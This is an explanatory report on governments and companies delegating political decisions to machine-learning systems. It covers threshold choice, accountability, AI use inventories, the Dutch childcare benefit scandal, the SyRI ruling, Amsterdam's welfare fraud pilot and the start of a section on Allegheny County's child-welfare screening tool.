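# Delegating political decisions to machine learning in governments and companies: risks and institutional responses

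## What it means to delegate a political decision, and why governments and companies do it

Governments and companies use machine-learning systems to help decide who receives a benefit, whom an agency investigates, which defendants wait for trial in jail and which posts millions of people see. These decisions give something to some people and take something from others. Legislatures, ministers, managers and judges used to make them with the help of clerks and written rules. Now software, often from an outside supplier, does part of the work, and the people affected may not know the software exists.

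A machine-learning system is software that learns its rule for turning inputs into outputs from data, instead of having a programmer write the rule. To build one that spots faulty benefit claims, developers collect past claims with known outcomes. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk prediction in criminal courts, describes training as fitting many versions of a formula to such records and keeping the version with the smallest prediction error. The formula then estimates the probability that a new claim is faulty, for instance 35%. Large language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini are also machine-learning systems, but they learn from text, and they answer questions and draft documents.

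### Why accuracy cannot settle a political decision

A political decision distributes benefits and burdens, or ranks values on which people reasonably disagree, so better prediction alone cannot settle it. For example, two people can agree that a family's welfare claim has a one-in-five chance of being wrong and still disagree about whether the welfare office should investigate the family. Weather forecasting is not political in this sense, because everyone has reason to prefer the more accurate forecast.

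In an invented example, an office receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are wrong. Its system gives each claim a score, and the office investigates every claim that scores above a threshold. A strict threshold requires a higher score for investigation than a loose one.

| | No investigations | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 0 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Wrong claims caught | 0 | 120 | 170 |
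| Wrong claims missed (false negatives) | 200 | 80 | 30 |
| Honest households investigated (false positives) | 0 | 380 | 1,330 |
| Claims classified correctly | 98% | 95.4% | 86.4% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 50 more wrong claims but puts 950 more honest households under investigation, or 19 for each extra wrong claim caught. The office can't use the accuracy figures in the bottom row to choose between them, because the most accurate policy is to investigate nobody. It has to decide how bad one error is compared with the other. If missing a wrong claim is more than 19 times as bad as investigating an honest household, the loose threshold is better. If it is less than about three times as bad (380 divided by 120), the office should not use the system. An office that uses the strict threshold is therefore treating a missed wrong claim as between about 3 and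 19 times as bad as investigating an honest household, even if nobody there has discussed it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same observation about courts, calling the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter". Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by using the area under the curve, which is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who went on to offend above one who did not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool 1; a review of six tools for pretrial decisions found values between 0.64 and 0.73. This measure is useful for comparing tools, but a court that adopts one of them still has to pick a threshold. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges disagree about where to set it, with stricter judges accepting the jailing of more people who would have done no harm and more lenient judges accepting the release of more people who will. Error totals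 also don't show who bears the mistakes, because error rates can differ between groups.

The question of who may draw the line comes before the question of where it goes. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) distinguish legitimacy, a decision-maker's entitlement to hold power over others, from how accurately, fairly or efficiently the decision-maker uses that power. Their example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, gained influence over pretrial detention, a state power, without going through any process that authorises public officials. Stone and Mittelstadt do not think every automated decision needs new authorisation. A lender that sets loan terms under existing law may already have the authority it needs. The problem arises when automation introduces new decision-makers or changes what existing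 ones can do, and in some cases they would rather abolish the system than authorise it.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving a system part of a decision. The smallest part is screening, in which the system sorts cases and people deal with the ones it picks out. Canada's immigration department, for example, uses AI to streamline routine, low-risk applications for temporary work permits, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the responsible minister. A system can also recommend an outcome, as when a risk-assessment tool recommends that a judge release a defendant. It can draft a letter, policy or regulation for a person to edit. Or it can make the decision itself, so that its output takes effect unless someone steps in, as happens when a social network's system orders the posts in a feed.

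These steps are a poor guide to how much power a system has. If a system screens 10,000 claims and officials look at only the 500 it selects, it has in practice decided the other 9,500. A system that writes a first draft sets the questions and wording that its editors start from. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, therefore reject full automation as the dividing line. They argue that a risk score that a judge merely consults may deserve more scrutiny than a fully automatic translation of company news.

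### The principal-agent problem and accountability

A principal is the person or body on whose behalf a decision is made and who should be able to correct it. Principals delegate work to agents who have time or skill that they lack. But an agent also knows more about the work than the principal does and may pursue other goals, and checking on the agent takes effort that the delegation was meant to save. Social scientists have long studied this as the principal-agent problem, which arises between ministers and civil servants and between owners and managers.

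Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, examine whether the standard assumptions of principal-agent theory hold for software. The knowledge gap between principal and agent remains and widens, because even technically trained administrators struggle to trace how a complex model arrived at an output. Software has no interests of its own, but its outputs can still diverge from what the principal wanted if the data are skewed or the objective is badly specified. The assumption that the principal sets the terms fits worst, because a public body often has to take a vendor's standard product and may be unable to take the work back once it has let go of the staff who did it by hand.

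Wuttke and colleagues tested how citizens react to such delegation in a UK survey experiment, using short scenarios about tax, welfare benefits and bail. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the scenarios mentioned that nobody could assess the system, reverse the delegation or challenge its decisions, both trust and perceived control fell sharply. People may react differently to a real welfare office than to a short scenario, but the first result suggests that good service alone may not win public consent.

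In a democracy, the chain of principals is long. Citizens elect a legislature, which instructs an agency, which buys a system from a company. In a business, it is less clear who the principal is. Loi and Spielkamp describe a woman who uses a social network because all her friends do, while its designers have tuned the feed to keep her looking at the screen. The system serves the company's managers well enough, but if it is also her delegate, choosing what she sees, it serves someone else's goal.

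The usual remedy for delegation is accountability. A decision-maker must tell a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or the voters, what it did, explain why, and face consequences. Loi and Spielkamp describe accountability as responsibility for the choice, answerability for the reasons behind it and exposure to sanction. They add that answerability requires someone with a right to demand the reasons, as well as someone willing to give them.

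In their example of how this breaks down, a clerk in a public personnel office ranks job applicants with CV-rating software. Management encourages her to use it for every post, but has trained her badly and gives her little time. She does not know that the software is unreliable for the post she is filling. If a rejected applicant asks why, she can answer honestly, but her answer will be worthless because she is mistaken about what the software can do. The applicant has no right to question her superiors. Punishing the clerk would not affect the people who chose the software, the training and the deadlines.

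### Five design choices

Anyone who delegates a decision to a machine-learning system makes at least five choices, deliberately or by default.

1. What the system predicts or optimises. Developers can seldom measure the thing that users care about, so they train the system on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Courts care about crime, for instance, but risk tools usually predict re-arrest or a new conviction, and those figures depend partly on how many police officers a district has.
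2. Which data it learns from. Records of past cases carry the habits of the officials who handled them. They also have holes: nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if a judge had released him.
3. Where the threshold lies.
4. What the human does. Human oversight is an arrangement in which a person can review, change or stop what a system decides. It can mean a fresh look at the whole file or a signature under a list, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, can turn the first into the second.
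5. How a person can challenge a decision. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to do so and have the decision changed. That requires knowing that a decision took place and finding someone with the authority to reverse it.

Most of a system's political content lies in these choices, and technical staff or suppliers often make the first three before any official sees a case. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed US federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed the developer.

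### How much governments delegate

US federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. According to Brookings, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses for 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 32 uses of generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later.

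The totals may overstate AI use in some ways and understate it in others. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's list grew from 18 entries to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to changed reporting of research projects, not to new use. Nearly 60% of uses with a known status were still in pilot or at an earlier stage. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department, parts of the intelligence services, and a great deal of everyday office software. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies certify that they use common commercial products, including chatbots, without listing each one, unless the use is "high-impact". An OMB official, Eric Ueland, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000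 employees in 2025.

Most entries concern office work and research. The high-impact category, which comes closest to political decisions, held 445 uses in 2025, about 12% of the total. It covers only uses in which the AI output is "the principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies listed another 110 uses separately as presumed high-impact but judged not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings researcher who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it is much easier to tell whether a system is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis. For example, a score that an official reads before deciding might or might not count as the principal basis. Brookings also found that the public record lacked some of the required information on safeguards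 for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation. These safeguards include testing, appeals and impact assessments, which are structured reviews, done before use, of whom a system may harm and what safeguards it needs.

Other countries have smaller registers and define their entries differently, so the counts are not comparable. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a list of over 400 systems, from early research to full operation, at 42 institutions. In the United Kingdom, central departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that affect the public. The UK Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records in May 2025 and mentioned tools that help officials assess eligibility for benefits. By April 2026 there were 125 records,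 according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

### Why they delegate

The reason governments give most often is volume. British public services handle around a billion small transactions a year, according to an estimate cited by Wuttke and colleagues, and many follow standard rules. The Canadian briefing note mentions backlogs in recalculating unemployment insurance claims and a growing number of requests for government records. A related reason is speed. When the UK Government published a batch of records in December 2024, it spoke of "quick and accurate decisions" and smaller backlogs. In November 2026, a paper for an Irish cabinet committee recommended AI as a way to improve services and waiting times, according to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026).

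Cost savings are harder to establish. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Canadian register, quotes the government's aim of making "public service more efficient". But the official in charge of Canada's data policy told reporters that the government was "still plumbing" what savings AI would bring (Global News). An official at the US State Department estimates that its chatbot saves employees about two hours a week on average, but this does not measure the quality of the work.

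Staff losses may be a stronger motive for delegation than expected savings. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a speech by Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture. Rojas called a human in the loop "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore", and wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the network. Rojas was talking about IT in general, not about farm subsidies or food aid, but the same reasoning applies there. The cuts that create the need for delegation also remove the people who would have checked the results. A customs official at the same event wanted to keep humans in the loop.

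Consistency is more plausibly a matter of justice. The economist Mullainathan describes a criminal justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge varies from day to day. Studies of asylum cases have found extreme variation among judges even when cases are assigned at random. A formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs, but it also repeats its mistakes and uses only the information someone recorded. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives this as a reason to let a person override the formula when the data contain errors or the case is unusual, and adds that people may see individual human judgment as more legitimate in itself.

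Governments also delegate decisions in the hope that software predicts better than officials do. The best-known evidence is a study of pretrial release that Jon Kleinberg and co-authors published in 2018. They trained a model on past cases and compared its predictions with what judges had done. Jailed defendants have no record of behaviour on release, but cases were assigned to judges almost at random. The researchers could therefore use the records of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants jailed by stricter judges might have behaved. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they ran simulations under several assumptions.

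Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulation, following the model could cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Both options reduced racial disparities. Choosing between them is a political decision that the model cannot make.

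Later results have been less encouraging. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the tools courts use are mostly simple point scores, much cruder than the 2018 model. One of these, the Public Safety Assessment, was tested in the first randomised trial of such a tool in real courtrooms, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw its advice followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. A comparison using the same tool found that it would have produced more false positives than the judges alone. In a study by Angelova and co-authors, some judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they made good use of details in the case file. Predictions that are more accurate in a study can therefore make no difference in court, and the quality of the particular tool and judge matters a good deal.

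The argument for delegating policymaking, as opposed to decisions in single cases, rests more on how poorly people do the job now than on prediction. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls seeing four men from the same school write a policy overnight in Downing Street, and describes a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales that the government introduced without a pilot. After the reform, the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%. Gilbert is persuasive about the weakness of the process, but it is less obvious that a machine would have fixed it, since ministers went ahead despite objections from probation staff.

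Some delegation happens because leaders want AI adopted. The last three US administrations have pushed for it. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably does not need the stricter risk controls (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). Canada's strategy calls for a "think AI" approach in all planning and funding requests, which means a department has to justify leaving AI out.

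The last motive, which officials do not state publicly, is that they can blame the system for a decision. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants, who chose between real donations that paid for either a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A for seven children. Participants could also delegate the choice, and they did so significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. They also rated the AI's moral abilities more highly when they had the option of delegating to it, which looks like a way to justify doing so. The participants were not officials with careers to protect, so the experiments show that the temptation exists but do not measure how often it governs policy.

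It is less certain that delegating a decision actually shifts the blame. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness*, asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about official errors and found that they blamed decision-makers less when AI had caused the error or assisted in it. However, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (2025) reports that citizens hold public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. They assigned less responsibility when the public body had bought the algorithm instead of building it. Because many deployed federal systems involve contractors, this effect could matter more than any general tendency to blame decision-makers less when AI is involved.

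Governments and companies weigh these motives differently. For a company, volume, speed and cost usually come first. A platform cannot pay people to rank every post, and a lender that predicts defaults slightly better than its rivals earns money from the difference. Avoiding blame matters in business too. Hüholt and Szech cite interviews by Freisinger and Schneider in which people facing a fictional layoff decision gave relief from responsibility as their main reason for choosing AI. Staff losses and political pressure to adopt AI affect public bodies more, and consistency matters more to them because the law generally requires them to treat like cases alike. Public bodies also serve people who cannot go elsewhere. A claimant has only one welfare office, whereas a customer who dislikes a bank's scoring can sometimes try another bank.

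## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, attempts to find welfare fraud by scoring claims have led to a national scandal and a court ruling against the state. Amsterdam then tried to build a scoring system that treated people fairly, tested it on real applicants and abandoned it.

### The tax authority's risk model

Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. Toeslagen, a department of the tax authority, pays it to more than half a million households. The department pays within eight weeks, before it can check the claim, and later recovers anything it thinks it should not have paid. Politicians chose this arrangement when they set up the scheme. It gets money to parents quickly but makes fraud easy, and from 2011 the department focused increasingly on fraud. Pressure to do so grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them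 at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

In 2013 the department began using a machine-learning system called the risk classification model to choose which claims its staff should check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how the model worked. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect claims. This produced a scorecard that gave points for a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. The more a claim resembled the incorrect examples, the closer its score came to 1, the maximum.

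Each month the model scored all claims, and officials checked the 100 with the highest scores by hand. In principle they checked every claim above 0.8 and then worked down the list. Staff capacity therefore helped set the threshold, and the department did not state how many honest families it was willing to investigate for each wrong claim it caught. Officials knew only that the system had picked a case, not which indicators had produced the score, so they could not judge whether the selection was justified.

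One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The model counted people with a second nationality as Dutch and made no distinction among foreigners. The department's director told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score alone. Foreigners who live in the country legally can claim the benefit, so nationality doesn't show whether a claim is valid. The regulator pointed out that the department could have combined nationality with registration or a residence permit, which would have matched the legal conditions more closely. The department dropped the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

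### How a flag became a debt

A high score did limited damage by itself, since it could delay a payment and usually led to a request for documents. Parents were ruined by the repayment demands that could follow. Because the department paid first and checked later, it could demand a year's benefit or more at once from parents who had already spent the money on childcare. It also interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the costs lost the benefit for the whole year. In a hypothetical case, a mother who received €12,000 and could not account for €300 of her own share would owe the full €12,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

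According to a news report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, a student named Leysner had three children under six when she received a bill for more than €100,000. She thought it was a mistake. The ordeal lasted nine years, during which she suffered depression and burnout and separated from the children's father.

Officials also looked for fraud without the model. A special team investigated organised fraud, often by targeting childcare agencies, and its staff routinely looked up the nationality of the parents involved. In 2014 the department requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, and found 6,074 who had claimed childcare benefit. These searches included Dutch citizens with a second nationality. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) lists dual nationality as a risk factor, which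 is true of the officials' searches but not of the model.

The tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). At 100 claims a month, the model would have sent officials about 7,200 claims in that time. If that rate held throughout, about four in five accusations must have started some other way, even if every claim the model picked led to one. On these figures, Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) gives the model too much of the blame when it presents the false accusations as a result of the algorithm. The model did make foreign parents more likely to come under suspicion, but the size of the debts came from the recovery rules.

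### Fines, resignation and compensation

In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million. Of this, €750,000 was for keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file when the department had no use for them. Another €1 million was for using nationality as an indicator in the model, and €1 million was for using it in fraud searches, both of which the regulator judged discriminatory. The minister accepted the findings and said this should never have happened.

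In July 2017 the head of the tax authority wrongly told the regulator that Toeslagen held no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Toeslagen's director corrected these statements only in April 2019. For almost two years, the only body with the legal power to inspect the system was working from false information, and parents were in a far weaker position to find out the truth.

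A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed in April 2022 (Holla, *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG*, 2023). It concerned a fraud blacklist on which the tax authority had registered at least 244,273 people, according to the decision in the government's official publications (Officiële Bekendmakingen). Staff also consulted the blacklist when they built risk models, so an unproven suspicion about one person could influence other people's scores.

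The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In February 2024 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that such a scandal could happen again unless officials changed how they viewed people's constitutional rights, Dutch News reported.

Nobody has a firm count of the families harmed. More than 69,000 parents applied for compensation, and the government finished assessing their applications at the end of 2025, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000. Government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, put average compensation at about €40,400 and the total at just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

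That number may be far too high. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that the overpayments had delayed help for real victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back. It did not expressly deny the finding but said it could not confirm a number without reopening every file.

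Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim more, but the state is behind schedule in handling these claims. The foundation that handles most of them completes about 300 a month and needs to reach 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027 (Dagblad010, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state also liable for harm to one affected parent's children (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling eight days later (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

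### The SyRI judgment

While the childcare scandal was unfolding, a court was examining another Dutch system, SyRI ("system risk indication"), which combined large amounts of government data to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government had run pilots for nearly a decade without a specific legal basis before parliament provided one in 2014, despite harsh criticism from the data protection authority. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* reports that the law passed without meaningful debate and that several legislators later had trouble remembering their part in it.

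In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law violated Article 8 of the convention, which protects private and family life. The court accepted that fraud detection met a "pressing social need", but found that the law did not strike the fair balance Article 8 requires between a measure's aim and its intrusion on privacy. The law had too few safeguards, and the court criticised a "serious lack of transparency" about how the system worked, as Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020) explains. The court added that SyRI might discriminate by income or migrant background, because the government used it in poor neighbourhoods, but that the court could not tell without more information.

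The court counted SyRI's secrecy against the state and did not require the claimants to prove that the system had wronged a particular person. They could hardly have proved this without knowing how it worked, so this legal ground matters to anyone who wants to challenge a similar system. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the judgment is final because the government did not appeal.

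Welfare scoring continued after the court struck down the SyRI law. Rotterdam had stopped using SyRI in 2019 but kept running its own scoring system until 2021, when it suspended the system after outside criticism. In 2023, journalists showed that the system had been biased against women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, with these failures in mind. Caseworkers in the city decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can then demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the investigations. The city wanted a model that would take over the caseworkers' decision, select fewer people and find more errors. The city predicted savings of €2.4 million a year.

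Lighthouse Reports obtained the code for Amsterdam's model and had the city run tests on its data. Its account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, describes a model with 15 features, including earlier benefit claims, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model that lets staff see how the features led to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

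The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model learned to predict whether staff had considered a case "investigation-worthy", a proxy label that the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried this label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data is likely to flag too many ordinary applications.

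Most of the bodies the city consulted approved the project, including its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and dropped some variables, including age, in response to its criticism. In March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop, and that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and the project's manager later told reporters that there had been "too much emotion in that group".

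The council's view does not seem unusual among benefit recipients. *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a Max Planck Society summary of a study on recipients' attitudes to AI in welfare, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of AI.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Before using the model, the city compared its errors across groups. There are several ways to do this, and they gave different answers. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version:

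| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group flagged wrongly (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model appears biased against foreigners on three of the measures. However, it was worse for Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

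City officials chose the false positive share because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and they thought the false discovery rate was mainly about efficiency. The choice is reasonable but political, and the elected city council had no vote on it. Council members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed".

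Better engineering would not have removed the need to choose. Suppose two groups each submit 5,000 claims, and 4% of the claims in group A and 1% in group B are wrong. A model catches 60% of the wrong claims and flags 4% of the honest ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 200 | 50 |
| Honest claims | 4,800 | 4,950 |
| Wrong claims caught (60%) | 120 | 30 |
| Honest claims flagged (4%) | 192 | 198 |
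| Total flags | 312 | 228 |
| Flags that are right | 38% | 13% |

In both groups, an honest person has a 4% chance of being investigated, and a person with a wrong claim has a 60% chance of being caught. The model also does well on Amsterdam's measure, since it wrongly flags 3.8% of group A and 4.0% of group B. But 38% of flags in group A are correct, compared with only 13% in group B, because group B has about as many honest people but only a quarter as many wrong claims.

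The office could try to make flags equally reliable in both groups. If it still caught 30 wrong claims in group B, it could flag only 48 honest ones there, so that 30 of the 78 flags, or 38%, were correct. It would then investigate about 1% of honest people in group B and 4% in group A, because other people in group A had made more errors.

In general, if *p* is the share of wrong claims in a group, *t* the share of those that the model catches and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags, then:

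wrong flags per right flag = (1 − *p*) / *p* × *f* / *t*

This gives 1.6 in group A and 6.6 in group B. If *f* and *t* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the results must differ, unless the model flags no honest claims. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports go too far in writing that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But it is mathematically impossible to close all the gaps while the groups have different error rates and the model makes mistakes.

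A real office also can't be sure of *p*, because it learns about wrong claims mostly from its own investigations. A group it has investigated more often, or more suspiciously, may appear to make more errors than the group actually does.

### The pilot

By the city's chosen measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality. In response, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more among the cases labelled as worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases. This made the model less likely to associate features common among migrants with a faulty application.

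On the test data, this almost eliminated the gap by nationality. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide unfair treatment of subgroups such as migrant women.

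In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The bias came back in the opposite direction:

| | More likely to be flagged wrongly: nationality | More likely to be flagged wrongly: sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch (by about 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low for ordinary applications, and the city could have fixed this by raising it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may account for part of a 22% difference in so few applications, but the city could not show that it did.

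The project team wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam handled its failure far better than the tax authority did. It measured errors by group, tested its own caseworkers in the same way, gave outsiders access and stopped within months. But ending the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that returning to them was a decision too. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times.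 The Participation Council had always considered the existing process discriminatory and had wanted the city to deal with the cost of living and the paperwork that recipients face.

### The algorithm register and the supervisor

The Dutch government now runs a public register in which government bodies describe their algorithms. Amsterdam submitted Smart Check before the pilot. Its entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists the data sources, the impact assessments and the officials who review a flag before anyone makes a decision, and it marks the system as out of use. The entry was last edited in September 2025, almost two years after the city stopped the pilot, but it still presents the model as better than staff at finding doubtful applications and fairer to almost all groups. It gives none of the pilot's results, so residents can't learn from it whether the model performed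 as the city hoped.

Coverage is a harder problem, because a register of this kind depends on government bodies to report their own systems, and the tax authority has a poor record of doing so. In findings published in Officiële Bekendmakingen (2025), the data protection regulator concluded that another of the tax authority's databases, RAM, had processed personal data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. The tax authority avoided supervision of RAM for years by not reporting it to its own data protection officer or to the regulator. An agency that breaks a legal duty to report a database is unlikely to list it in a public register.

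The same regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms in the Netherlands since 2023. It can fine agencies and has done so, but the tax authority has been slow to change. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), five years after its report on the childcare model, the regulator urgently asked the tax authority for a plan to test its automated selection tools against privacy law, including the limits on decisions made entirely by machine. The regulator's *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026) shows that by March 2026 the tax authority was under intensified supervision and the regulator was reassessing how the tax authority organises privacy protection. Two months later a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare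 benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

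## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: does a human in charge keep control?

The Dutch officials who checked the risk model's selections could not see why it had picked a claim. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are in a stronger position because they can read the records behind a risk score and decide what to do about it, and they often overrule it. The county, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh, has used the score since August 2016 and has let outside researchers study the results. Their work provides unusually good evidence of how people use a model's output when they are free to ignore it.

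### From a phone call to a score

The process begins when a teacher, doctor, relative or neighbour reports a concern about a child. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse. Most reports mainly concern neglect, and the county can choose whether to investigate those. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) describes the next steps in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). A call screener takes down the allegation and adds the other people in the household. The screener looks them all up in a data warehouse that joins records from child welfare, the courts, the jail and other services. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

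For each child in the household, the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, then converts it into a score from 1 to 20. The score is a rank, and each step originally covered a twentieth of cases. A 20 therefore places a child among those at highest risk but does not give the probability of removal. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

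A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. That version predicted both whether a child would be removed from home and whether someone would report the child again, and it showed the screener the highest score. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an example with two children. The older scored 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, and the younger scored 7 and 11, so the screener saw 15. The county later dropped the second prediction because people may report a family repeatedly for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect.

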